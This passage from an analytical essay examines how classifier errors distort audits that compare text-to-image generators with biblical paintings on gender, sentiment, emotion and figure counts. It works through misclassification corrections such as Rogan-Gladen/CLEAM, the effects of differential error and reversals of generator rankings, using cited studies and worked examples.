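A score of 0.15 doesn't necessarily mean that a generator's pictures are more positive or more negative than the paintings. As with gender, the audit averages differences over pairs of pictures, so ordinary variation within each set also raises the result. If the generated pictures and the paintings had exactly the same bell-shaped distribution of sentiment, with a standard deviation of σ, the expected difference would be:

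average difference = 2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ

With a standard deviation of 0.13, that is about 0.15, the same as Midjourney's score on the Last Supper. The published averages alone aren't enough to tell whether Midjourney's pictures differed in mood from the paintings or just varied as much as the paintings did.

The gap between DALL·E 2 and Midjourney on the Last Supper is also suspiciously small. DALL·E 2's pictures were mostly of unreadable lettering, yet they scored only 0.025 worse than Midjourney's. Three Stable Diffusion variants (SG, SAI and RW) scored within 0.003 of Midjourney. If the score measured the mood of the scene, pictures of lettering should have scored much worse than pictures of a supper.

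### How far people agree

The roughly fifty people in the audit's survey disagreed about the paintings' sentiment even more than about the figures' gender and age. Larger studies suggest such disagreement is normal.

*ArtEmis* (Achlioptas, Ovsjanikov and colleagues) collected 454,684 responses to 80,031 artworks. At least five people chose their main reaction to each work from eight emotions or "something else". Only 45.6 per cent of the works had a strong majority for one emotion. For 61 per cent, at least one person chose a positive emotion and at least one chose a negative emotion.

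Mohammad and Kiritchenko asked about ten people to label each work. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is like Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters. It ranged from close to 0 to 0.31, depending on the emotion and the style of art, and was higher for older styles than for modern art and for works that showed a face. Biblical paintings are therefore probably among the easier works to label consistently, although even 0.31 is not high.

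Titles also affected the answers. People labelled each work once without its title and once with it, and chose exactly the same set of emotions only 53 per cent of the time. Some answers would probably have changed anyway, since there were twenty options. Still, someone who knows that a picture shows Abraham and Isaac has information that the audit's sentiment network never receives.

### Vision-language models and emotion in art

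A vision-language model may recognise the story in an artwork without being told it. *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (Padó and Thomas, 2025) tested three such models with eight questions about each of 38 artworks and judged the answers by hand. The models described concrete scenes well and often named the right emotion. One recognised sculptures of the *pietà*, in which Mary holds the dead Christ, and connected them with grief.

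The models did worse with symbols, allegories and abstract art. Padó and Thomas showed them Delacroix's painting of Medea, who murders her children in Greek myth. One model described a tender moment between a mother and child, despite the dagger in her hand. The answers were also inconsistent. A model called a stormy landscape by Corot peaceful in one answer and negative in the next.

Models are only modestly accurate when they have to choose a single emotion. Mai and colleagues tested six versions of two models on artworks from EmoArt, with twelve emotions to choose from. The best version was correct 54.9 per cent of the time. But 2,872 of the 5,532 works had the label "calm", so a program that always answered "calm" would have scored about 52 per cent, and the other five versions did worse.

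However, the best model did more than repeat the most common label. Mai and colleagues also report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each emotion and weights all twelve equally. The model scored 0.206 out of 1, while always predicting "calm" would score about 0.06.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-Grounded Selective Reasoning for Artwork Emotion Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness. Without extra training, four models chose the right emotion for only 19 to 29 per cent of artworks, though they correctly judged whether it was positive or negative for 77 to 87 per cent. Always answering "positive" might have done as well on the second task, because 88 per cent of the works in the full EmoArt collection have a positive label. However, the researchers chose their works for emotional variety, which probably lowered the share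 of positive ones.

These three studies used fairly small models that anyone can download, so the results don't show what the largest models of 2026 can do. The two EmoArt tests also took their "correct" emotions from GPT-4o, so a model that agreed with most human viewers but not with GPT-4o would have lost marks.

### Approving a label and choosing one

*EmoArt* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 132,664 artworks and had ten trained annotators review a sample of 5,600. The annotators approved 91.47 per cent of the emotion labels and agreed with one another 85.25 per cent of the time about whether a label was right. These results seem to contradict the low human agreement in other studies.

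People are more likely to approve a proposed label than to choose it independently, because several labels may be acceptable for one picture. Suppose half of viewers would call a landscape "calm", 30 per cent would choose "contentment" and 20 per cent "glad", but all of them would accept any of the three. If GPT-4o proposes "calm", every viewer will approve it, though only half would have chosen it themselves. Two viewers choosing independently would agree 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Seeing the proposed label first may also make people more inclined to accept it.

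ArtEmis provides direct evidence that people can find a reaction to an artwork reasonable even when viewers differ in the emotions they feel. Achlioptas and colleagues showed people other viewers' reactions, with the reasons for them, and asked whether each was a realistic and reasonable response to the artwork. People accepted 97.5 per cent of them, even though fewer than half of the artworks in the collection had a strong majority for any one emotion.

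A vague label can pass such a review especially easily, and "calm" makes up 56 per cent of EmoArt's labels. In Nightingale's *AI, Orientalism, and "Calm" Art*, the data scientist Nastassia Shaveika points out that GPT-4o gave this label to a fifteenth-century fresco of Saint Stephen's funeral. She also asked the older GPT-4 to label 23 artworks, first with a plain prompt and then with instructions not to default to "calm" or "contentment" and to explain its choice. With the second prompt, GPT-4 changed 11 labels and stopped using "calm".

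Telling a model to avoid a label will make that label rarer, so the drop doesn't prove that the first answers were wrong, but it does show how much the labels can depend on the prompt. Reviewers might have approved many labels from either set, so a high approval rate wouldn't show which set was closer to what they felt. To find out, an auditor would have to ask people to choose an emotion without seeing the model's answer, then count how often the two matched.

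## How classifier errors distort differences between art and generated images

An auditor can measure how often the classifier is wrong by having people label some of the audited pictures. A short formula then converts those error rates into the error in a result, such as the measured share of women. Inverting the formula can remove much of that error.

### From the true share to the measured share

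A figure can get the label "woman" in two ways. Either it is a woman whom the classifier recognises, or it is a man whom the classifier mislabels. The first group depends on recall, and the second on the false-label rate, the share of men who get the label "woman" by mistake. Adding the two groups gives the measured share:

measured share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-label rate

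In the invented confusion matrix for paintings, 40 per cent of the figures were women, recall was 90 per cent and the false-label rate was 30 per cent. The formula gives 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.54, which matches the column total.

Missed women and mislabelled men offset each other, so a measured share can be right even when many labels are wrong. For given error rates, this happens at only one true share:

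balance point = false-label rate / (false-label rate + 1 − recall)

With the rates above, the balance point is 75 per cent. The classifier overstates any share below that and understates any share above it.

To recover the true share, the auditor rearranges the first formula:

true share = (measured share − false-label rate) / (recall − false-label rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease testing, where a test also misses some cases and gives some false positives. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections (0.941) and given a false positive to 1 of 32 uninfected people (0.031). The corrected figure is (0.053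 − 0.031) / (0.941 − 0.031), or about 2.4 per cent, less than half the measured 5.3 per cent.

The corrected figure has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true infection rate could be close to zero or several times the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. An auditor who corrects for a classifier's errors can have the same problem.

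Researchers have recently started using the formula in AI evaluation, where one model often grades another's answers. Both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) use it to correct the grades.

### The same model for counts

A person detector can put a false box anywhere in a picture, so its false detections are a number per picture rather than a rate:

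detected number = recall × true number + false detections

Suppose every Last Supper, painted or generated, shows thirteen people. If the detector finds 70 per cent of the painted figures and adds an average of 0.5 false boxes per picture, its average count will be 9.6 people, the same as in the biblical audit. If it finds 90 per cent of the generated figures and adds 0.2 false boxes per picture, its average count will be 11.9. The auditor would see a gap of 2.3 people between two sets of pictures that show the same number. To match the paintings' 9.6, the generated images would have to show an average of 10.4 people, 2.6 fewer than the paintings actually show.

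The correction is to multiply the number of detections by precision, which removes the false ones, and then divide by recall. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar registries, corrects a detector's counts of solar installations this way. The researchers measured precision by checking a sample of detections by hand, and recall by checking how many of a separate set of installations the detector had found.

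Recall there was about 0.65 and barely depended on an installation's size. Recall for painted people depends heavily on their size, as the tiny workers on Bruegel's tower show, so an auditor would need to measure it separately for large and small figures.

### The same errors in both sources

If the error rates are the same for paintings and generated images, the false-label rate cancels out when the auditor subtracts one share from the other:

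measured gap = (recall − false-label rate) × true gap

The bracket is less than 1 for any imperfect classifier, so the measured gap is smaller than the real one. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) measured this effect on sets of celebrity photographs they had mixed in known proportions. Their network sorted faces by whether they looked young, with a recall of 74.9 per cent for one class and a false-label rate of 14.8 per cent. That class made up 90 per cent of one set and 50 per cent of another, but the network measured 69 and 45 per cent, which reduced a true gap of 40 points to 24.

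Classifier errors affect counts similarly. If recall and false detections are the same in both sources, the false detections cancel and the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by recall. The measured gap is smaller but has the same sign, so the auditor can say which source has more women but not how many more.

### Different errors in each source

With differential error, the false-label rates no longer cancel out. Suppose women make up 10 per cent of the figures in both the paintings and the generated images. The classifier has a recall of 80 per cent and a false-label rate of 21 per cent on the paintings, and 95 and 5 per cent on the generated images. The measured shares are:

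paintings: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.21 = 0.269

generated images: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.140

The auditor would conclude that the painters included nearly twice as many women as the generator did. The false-label rate for paintings is about the same as the network's rate on the painted Last Suppers in the biblical audit. The 80 per cent recall is an assumption and probably too high, given how often the network seems to have missed Eve, and both rates for generated images are invented.

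When the true shares are equal, the false gap has two parts:

false gap = true share × difference in recall + (1 − true share) × difference in false-label rate

Here that is 0.10 × (−0.15) + 0.90 × 0.16, or 12.9 points. Lower recall on the paintings slightly reduces the gap, but the mislabelled men matter far more because there are nine times as many men as women. The same classifier gives very different results if the true share changes:

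| True share of women in both sources | Measured in paintings | Measured in generated images | False gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.9% | 14.0% | +12.9 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50.0% | +0.5 |
| 90% | 74.1% | 86.0% | −11.9 |

An auditor who tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women and compared only the totals would see almost no problem. But the same classifier would overstate the share of women in paintings of the Last Supper and understate it in scenes of Pharaoh's daughter and her maidens.

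Differential error can also hide a real gap. If 24.3 per cent of a generator's figures were women, the measured share would be 26.9 per cent, the same as for the paintings, where the true share is 10 per cent. If the audit scored similarity, this generator would score higher than one that drew the correct share.

Collecting more pictures doesn't remove the false gap of 12.9 points. With 10,000 figures from each source, the 95 per cent interval would extend only about 1.1 points either side of it, and so would exclude the true difference, which is zero.

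### Why rare classes suffer most

As the true share of a class approaches zero, its measured share approaches the rate at which the classifier wrongly assigns other images to that class, so the result depends more on the classifier's errors than on what the images show.

A test by Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, shows how large the effect can be. They were studying which words in a prompt lead Stable Diffusion to draw men or women, and they used CLIP to label gender. To check CLIP, they generated pictures from "a respected doctor at the hospital" and variations on it, cut out the people, and compared CLIP's labels with DeepFace's. The published rates imply these counts:

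| DeepFace's label | CLIP: woman | CLIP: man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Man | 21 | 106 | 127 |
| Total | 33 | 107 | 140 |

If DeepFace's labels are correct, CLIP counted 33 women when there were only 13, and so measured their share as 24 per cent instead of 9 per cent. CLIP missed only one woman and mislabelled only one man in six, but there were almost ten times as many men as women, so nearly two-thirds of the figures it labelled as women were men (a precision of 36 per cent). With the same error rates and 70 people of each gender, its precision would have been 85 per cent and the measured share of women about 54 per cent.

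Lin and colleagues took the results as evidence that CLIP agrees with other classifiers and is largely unbiased. CLIP and DeepFace agreed on 84 per cent of the people, but a program that labelled everyone a man would have agreed with DeepFace on 91 per cent.

The table is weaker evidence about CLIP's errors, because it compares CLIP with another classifier, DeepFace, rather than with human labels. Some of the 21 "men" may be women whom DeepFace mislabelled. Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace recognised only about half of the women's faces generated by a later version of Stable Diffusion. If it also missed half of the women here, there were about 25, and CLIP's count of 33 was closer than DeepFace's 13.

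Using one classifier to check another is safer when both make few mistakes. On the 1,832 generated faces in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, CLIP, DeepFace and FairFace agreed closely on gender, scoring 0.94 out of 1. But comparing their labels can't reveal a mistake that all three make, such as labelling every long-haired man in a robe as female.

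### Working backwards from a result

The formula can also show how large a classifier's errors would have to be to produce a result by themselves. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), DeepFace labelled 76.4 per cent of 8,100 generated images male. The paper argues that classifier error could explain such a large departure from 50 per cent only if the error were implausibly large and consistently in one direction.

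If half the figures were really women and DeepFace labelled every man correctly, it would produce that result by labelling only 47 per cent of the women correctly. Such a low rate is not implausible in general, given DeepFace's results in the tests by Doh and colleagues.

The researchers' own check is better evidence. One of them labelled a random sample of 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. If DeepFace had turned an even split into 76.4 per cent men, about 13 of its 50 labels should have been wrong. Two errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent. Even if all those errors were women labelled as men, men would still make up about 63 per cent of the images. The finding that the generators mostly drew men therefore holds, provided the researcher's labels were right.

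The check gives much less support to the results for individual occupations. The researchers report 80 combinations of occupation and open-source generator, so 50 labelled images are too few to show whether DeepFace did worse on female mechanics than on female nurses, for example. They flag 16 combinations as too close to 50 per cent to interpret, but the margin they use covers only chance variation in the images, not DeepFace's errors.

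### A test on hand-labelled generated images

Teo and colleagues carried out the most direct test of these formulas on generated images. They collected about 9,000 images from each of two generators that draw only faces, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. They also collected about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, using four prompts that didn't mention gender.

Four crowd workers labelled each image, and the researchers used the majority label as the standard. They discarded images that workers marked as unidentifiable, about 3 per cent of the faces from the two face generators and 1 per cent of those from Stable Diffusion. All four workers agreed on 97 per cent of the images from the face generators and 99 per cent of those from Stable Diffusion, so these images were much easier to label than a crowded painting.

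Teo and colleagues then compared the hand labels with the output of four networks trained on photographs of faces. For each measurement they drew 30 batches of 400 images and averaged the results. According to the hand labels, 64.2 per cent of StyleGAN2's faces were women. These are the networks' results:

| Network | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Measured share of women | Corrected share |
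|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

ResNet-18 was about 97 per cent accurate, but its estimate was still 3.2 points off the true share of 64.2 per cent, a relative error of 4.98 per cent. The correction reduced this error to 0.62 per cent. VGG-16 improved even more, from 17.13 to 0.93 per cent. With well-measured error rates, the corrected VGG-16 estimate was closer to the true share than the uncorrected estimate from ResNet-18, the better classifier.

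Teo and colleagues call their method CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. Its central formula is algebraically the same as Rogan and Gladen's.

Average accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the error. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both labelled black hair with an average accuracy of 88 per cent, but their relative errors on StyleGAN2 were 6.84 and 11.98 per cent. ResNet-34 made more of its mistakes on the larger class, so fewer of them cancelled out.

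For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used CLIP, which labelled 99.8 per cent of women and 97.5 per cent of men correctly. Each prompt began "A photo with the face of":

| End of prompt | Women, hand labels | Women, CLIP | Women, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

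The relative error was 9.14 per cent for "an individual", the prompt with the smallest share of women, and 1.49 per cent for "a person". Neither error much affects the comparison between prompts. Changing "one person" to "a person" raised the true share of women by 32 points, and the rise was nearly the same in CLIP's uncorrected labels. Auditors need to correct the labels mainly when the difference they are measuring is small or the classifier's errors are large.

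### Improvements smaller than the error

Earlier research on making generators fairer often reported small differences. Teo and colleagues calculated that importance weighting, a well-known method, improved on its baseline by 2.35 per cent in relative terms. Two later methods, one by Teo's team, improved on importance weighting by 0.75 and 0.32 per cent. All three improvements are smaller than ResNet-18's error of 4.98 per cent.

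The comparison makes the earlier results doubtful but doesn't show that they were wrong. If the classifier had the same error rates on both generators, most of the error would cancel, and ResNet-18 would shrink the difference by only about 7 per cent. But a small difference in error rates could produce the 0.32 per cent improvement, which corresponds to a change in the larger class's share from about 57.6 to 57.4 per cent. The classifier's recall for that class could produce this change if it differed by a quarter of a percentage point between the two generators.

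Differences of that size are plausible. Teo and colleagues report that ResNet-18 correctly labelled 94.0 per cent of the women generated by StyleGAN2 and 95.7 per cent of those generated by StyleSwin, a difference of 1.7 points. The exact difference is uncertain because these rates don't quite reproduce the measured share for StyleSwin, but it would need to be far smaller than 1.7 points to have a negligible effect here.

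Teo and colleagues also retrained a generator with and without importance weighting. With weighting, the uncorrected share of the larger gender fell from 72.7 to 68.0 per cent, and the corrected share fell from 73.8 to 69.0. The corrected intervals didn't overlap, so importance weighting worked in this case. Both generators looked slightly fairer than they were in the uncorrected measurements, but the measured improvement was almost the same, at 4.7 points uncorrected and 4.8 corrected.

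### What the corrected intervals leave out

CLEAM also gives a 95 per cent interval for each share. For the two face generators, the study reports 16 of these intervals, covering gender and black hair with four networks. Only 11 contain the share from the hand labels, whereas about 15 should. One likely reason is that the method treats the classifier's error rates as exact and allows only for variation between batches of images.

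The fuller formula that Edwards and colleagues give includes the uncertainty in the error rates:

standard error = √[m(1 − m)/n + t²r(1 − r)/w + (1 − t)²f(1 − f)/v] / (r − f)

Here m is the measured share among n classified figures, t is the corrected share, r is recall and f is the false-label rate. People labelled w women and v men to measure r and f.

Suppose the classifier has labelled 1,000 figures in the paintings, with a measured share of 26.9 per cent women, and people have labelled 200 other figures, 20 women and 180 men. The corrected share is then 10 per cent, with a standard error of 5.4 points and a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 21 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the false-label rate, which is estimated from the men, so labelling more men would reduce the standard error more than labelling more women.

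The correction also works for more than two labels, at least in principle. For age, the auditor writes one equation for each age band:

measured share of band i = Σⱼ (share of band j that gets label i) × (true share of band j)

The auditor then solves all the equations together. The Levi–Hassner network has eight bands, so its confusion matrix would have 64 entries. People would have to label many figures in every band, and biblical paintings may contain very few figures in some bands. Teo and colleagues set out the method for three labels but tested it only for two.

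### When the correction fails

The correction depends on error rates that apply to the audited pictures, but auditors are often tempted to use rates from photographs. Lin and colleagues also tested CLIP on 162,770 celebrity photographs, where it recognised nearly all the women and mislabelled only 4 per cent of the men. Those rates would give a corrected share of women in the doctor pictures of (0.236 − 0.04) / (1.00 − 0.04), or about 20 per cent. The share was 9 per cent according to DeepFace's labels, so the correction would have removed only about a quarter of the error.

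The solar audit similarly estimates that error rates from the model's own tests would have understated the true error by about 40 per cent, because those tests didn't cover the later steps that filtered the detections.

Error rates measured on one set of images can sometimes be used to correct results for another. Teo and colleagues took their rates from photographs in CelebA-HQ, the collection used to train both face generators. ResNet-18 correctly labelled 94.7 per cent of the women in those photographs and 94.0 per cent of the women generated by StyleGAN2. Using rates from the generated images instead would have reduced the average error of the four networks only from 0.90 to 0.68 per cent. But these generators closely imitate the photographs. Teo and colleagues warn that the correction will perform poorly if the validation images differ much from the audited ones, and photographs of celebrities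 differ much from Baroque paintings.

Error rates can also vary between prompts or styles from a single generator. In tests by Doh and colleagues, DeepFace recognised 51.1 per cent of women when the prompt named no trait but only 11.3 per cent when it asked for an "unhappy" woman. Suppose an auditor has a set of images of unhappy people, who are common in scenes of the expulsion from Eden, and half of them are women. If DeepFace mislabelled 0.4 per cent of men as women under both prompts, an auditor who corrected the count using the 51.1 per cent rate would estimate that only about 11 per cent of the people were women.

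Sharing one set of error rates between two sources is especially risky in a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with an AI model that graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One of them, Gemma 3, was really 4.8 points more accurate than the other, Qwen 2.5, but the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

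| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and its interval clearly excluded the true value. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Paintings and generated images probably differ at least as much for a face classifier as two models' answers do for an AI grader, so an audit that corrects its results needs separate error rates for each source.

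Fiedler's separate estimate was so uncertain because the grader's recall for Gemma was only about 9 points above its false-label rate. The correction divides by that difference, so a small difference magnifies any error in the measured share. With a recall of 55 per cent and a false-label rate of 45 per cent, a one-point error in the measured share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share. If the two rates are equal, the measured share is the same whatever the pictures show, so no formula can recover the true share from it.

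An impossible result suggests that the error rates don't fit the pictures. In the main experiment by Lin and colleagues, CLIP labelled 16.0 per cent of the images from the original doctor prompt female. Their comparison with DeepFace implies a false-label rate of 16.5 per cent, so the corrected share of women would be about −0.7 per cent. Such a small shortfall could be due to chance, or to measuring the error rates on cut-out people when CLIP seems to have labelled whole pictures in the main experiment. But a plausible result doesn't guarantee that the rates are right. The rates borrowed from celebrity photographs gave 20 per cent women, which is believable for pictures of doctors but more than twice the share DeepFace found.

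## When classifier errors change the ranking of generators

Many readers of an audit remember only the order of the generators. That order can survive large errors in the figures behind it, because it depends on how the errors for two generators compare:

measured gap = true gap + (error for generator A − error for generator B)

The order of two generators reverses if the difference between the classifier's errors is larger than the true gap and has the opposite sign. Suppose women make up 40 per cent of the figures in generator A's images and 36 per cent of those in B's. A classifier that overstates A's share by 10 points and B's by 12 gives 50 and 48 per cent, so A still ranks higher. A classifier that understates A's share by 1 point and overstates B's by 4 gives 39 and 40 per cent. Both of its estimates are closer to the truth, but they rank B above A.

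If a classifier has the same error rates on every generator's images, its errors shrink the gaps between the generators' raw shares but can't reverse their order, as long as its recall is higher than its false-label rate.

### Ranking by distance from a reference

However, a classifier that makes the same errors on both generators can reverse their ranking by closeness to a target. Suppose the target is 50 per cent women, and the true shares are 44 per cent for generator A and 58 per cent for generator B. A is 6 points away and B is 8, so A should rank first. A classifier that recognises 85 per cent of women and mislabels 5 per cent of men as women would measure 40.2 per cent for A and 51.4 per cent for B. A would then appear to be 9.8 points from the target and B 1.4, so B would rank first.

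The generator with the lower share is closer to the target if the target is below the midpoint between the two generators' shares, and the other generator is closer if the target is above it. In the example, the true midpoint is 51 per cent, just above the target. The classifier's errors lowered the measured midpoint to 45.8 per cent, below the target, which reversed the ranking.

The target in this example is a fixed number. If the classifier had also measured the target, with the same errors, the target would have shifted along with the generators' results and the ranking would have stayed the same. An audit that uses paintings as the target can rely on this only if the classifier makes the same errors on paintings as on generated images.

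### Three generators and seven classifiers

In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers rank real generators correctly. They wrote 100 prompts on the pattern "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer" and generated 20 images per prompt with each of three generators: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD 3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Two people labelled all 6,000 images and could tell the person's gender in about 87.5 per cent of them, which the researchers call clear images. The rest showed several people, nobody, or someone whose face was hidden or blurred.

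For each prompt, the researchers calculated a bias score from the numbers of men and women:

bias score = |men − women| / (men + women)

Fifteen men and five women give a score of 0.5. A generator's overall score is the average over the 100 prompts, so 0 means an even split on every prompt and 1 means that every prompt produced only one gender. They then repeated the calculation with labels from seven classifiers:

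| Source of labels | SDXL | SD 3 | Dreamlike | Accuracy | Clear images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 | – | – |
| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 | 95.5% | 100% |
| CLIP-Prob | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 | 98.2% | 19.1% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 0.813 | 0.764 | 0.718 | 78.3% | 66.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.662 | 96.6% | 63.7% |
| Face++ | 0.768 | no result | 0.594 | 91.6% | 97.9% |
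| MiVOLO | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.613 | 94.0% | 98.9% |
| FairFace | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 | 95.8% | 98.4% |

CLIP-Prob and CLIP-Uncertain are versions of CLIP that discard images when the gender seems uncertain. Accuracy covers only the clear images each classifier kept.

Two of the seven classifiers ranked the generators in the wrong order. According to the human labels, Dreamlike is the least biased generator by a wide margin, but CLIP-Prob put it second, behind SD 3. It overstated Dreamlike's score by 0.170 and SD 3's by 0.064, and the difference of 0.106 is slightly larger than the true gap of 0.099 between the two generators. Plain CLIP swapped SDXL and SD 3, which are only 0.022 apart, by understating SDXL's score by 0.066 and SD 3's by 0.029. SDXL and SD 3 are so close that a new batch of images might reverse their order even with perfect labels.

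Accuracy was a poor predictor of which classifiers would rank the generators correctly. CLIP-Prob was the most accurate of the seven. CLIP-Uncertain was the least accurate and recognised only 37 per cent of women, but it still ranked the generators correctly. Its errors were large but, perhaps by luck, did not favour the wrong generator.

A classifier can also get a generator's overall score right but individual prompts wrong. MiVOLO's score for SDXL was only 0.007 too high. On single prompts, scored from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), it was off by an average of 0.158, compared with 0.092 for FairFace. MiVOLO's errors evidently cancelled out over the 100 prompts, but they wouldn't in a ranking of generators based only on pictures of lawyers.

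### How an accurate classifier produced the wrong order

CLIP-Prob uses a filter from *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023). To exclude faces too blurred or hidden to judge, the filter keeps an image only if CLIP gives one gender a probability of at least 0.9. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, it removed 98 per cent of the unclear images, but also 4,244 of the roughly 5,250 clear ones. This left each generator with an average of about three clear images per prompt.

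Having so few images inflates the bias score, because small samples are often unbalanced by chance. Suppose a generator is equally likely to draw a man or a woman, and the filter keeps four of its images for a prompt. All four show the same gender with probability 2/16, for a score of 1. They split three to one with probability 8/16, for a score of 0.5, and evenly with probability 6/16, for a score of 0. The average score is 0.375, although the generator has no bias. With all 20 images the average would be 0.176, so even the scores from human labels are somewhat inflated.

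The inflation is much smaller for generators that strongly favour one gender:

| True share of men | Score with unlimited images | Average score with 20 images | Average score with 4 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.176 | 0.375 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.492 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.804 |

A filter that discards most images therefore raises the scores of balanced generators the most. Dreamlike was the most balanced of the three, with men in 49 per cent of its images and women in 39 per cent, and CLIP-Prob overstated its score the most. Small samples may not be the only cause, since the filter may also have favoured stereotypical-looking men and women.

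The same filter did less harm in the study it came from. Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images per prompt for each occupation, so even if the filter had removed four-fifths of them, 100 would have remained, and a balanced generator would have scored about 0.08.

Plain CLIP has the opposite problem, because it labels every image, even those with nobody in them. Unclear images made up 18 per cent of SDXL's output but 7 per cent of SD 3's. If CLIP's labels for these images were more evenly mixed than its labels for clear ones, they would have lowered SDXL's score more than SD 3's, which would explain the swap in their ranking.

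Lyu and colleagues then built a classifier that avoids both problems. It discards images without a clear face, and images where a second person is more than half as large as the main one. It then cuts out the main person and has CLIP label the gender. This version kept 97.5 per cent of the clear images, removed 83 per cent of the unclear ones, and ranked the generators correctly, with scores of 0.756, 0.721 and 0.628. The researchers designed and tested it on the same 6,000 images, so it may do less well on others. It also can't be used on paintings of the Last Supper, because the filter would discard them for showing too many people.

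### Recounting the figures in the Sacrifice of Isaac

In the biblical audit, an error in measuring the paintings could change the ranking of the generators even if every generated image were measured correctly. The detector found an average of 1.6 people in the five paintings of the sacrifice of Isaac, although the scene has at least two, or three with the angel.

The paintings support the higher numbers. Those by Rembrandt, Titian, Caravaggio and Cavarozzi all show Abraham, Isaac and an angel. The fifth is by Lucas Gassel, who specialised in landscapes with small figures, so it is the most likely source of the detector's count of zero. If Gassel's painting shows at least Abraham and Isaac, the average for the five is at least 2.8 with angels and at least 2 without them. It could be higher, because a landscape has room for the two servants who wait nearby in Genesis.

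The table shows how far the averages that Makimei and colleagues report for the generated pictures are from 1.6, 2 and 3 people. Ranks are in brackets.

| Generator | Average detected | Distance from 1.6 | Distance from 2 | Distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAI | 1.82 | 0.22 (1) | 0.18 (1) | 1.18 (5) |
| CV | 1.36 | 0.24 (2) | 0.64 (3) | 1.64 (6) |
| RW | 1.19 | 0.42 (3) | 0.82 (5) | 1.82 (7) |
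| NS | 1.17 | 0.43 (4) | 0.83 (6) | 1.83 (8) |
| PH | 2.59 | 0.99 (5) | 0.59 (2) | 0.41 (4) |
| SG | 2.70 | 1.10 (6) | 0.70 (4) | 0.31 (3) |
| Midjourney | 2.95 | 1.35 (7) | 0.95 (7) | 0.05 (2) |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.22 | 1.38 (8) | 1.78 (9) | 2.78 (9) |
| DA | 3.01 | 1.41 (9) | 1.01 (8) | 0.01 (1) |

With a reference of 1.6 people, Midjourney and DALL·E 2 are almost equally far from the paintings, even though the classifier detected about three people in Midjourney's pictures and usually none in DALL·E 2's. With a reference of 3, Midjourney ranks second and DALL·E 2 last, while DA moves from last to first. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.37, so generators that rank high with one reference tend to rank low with the other.

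The audit's overall scores for Isaac show a similar oddity. DALL·E 2 drew almost nobody, yet it scored 0.1333, better than SG (0.1364), PH (0.1407) and DA (0.1515), which drew about the right number of figures. Apart from Midjourney, these three had the average counts closest to 3. The undercount in the paintings probably helped DALL·E 2 rank ahead of them, though other measurements also contribute to the overall scores.

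Correcting only the paintings could create a new error, because the detector also misses people in generated images. If it found 70 per cent of the people in every generator's pictures and drew no false boxes, Midjourney's true average would be 4.2 and SAI's 2.6. Compared with three people in the paintings, SAI would again rank first and Midjourney fifth, while DALL·E 2 would still be last. The decision whether to count angels as people, which determines whether the figure for the paintings is 2 or 3, has to apply to the generated pictures too, since some of Midjourney's detected people may be angels.

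Detectors sometimes miss obvious objects in generated images. *GenEval* (2023), a widely used test, runs a detector over generated images to check whether they contain the right number of each object in the prompt. When it was introduced, its judgments matched those of human annotators in 91 per cent of 860 cases where all five annotators agreed. *DynEval* (2026) reports that its detector often misses clearly visible objects in both real photographs and generated images.

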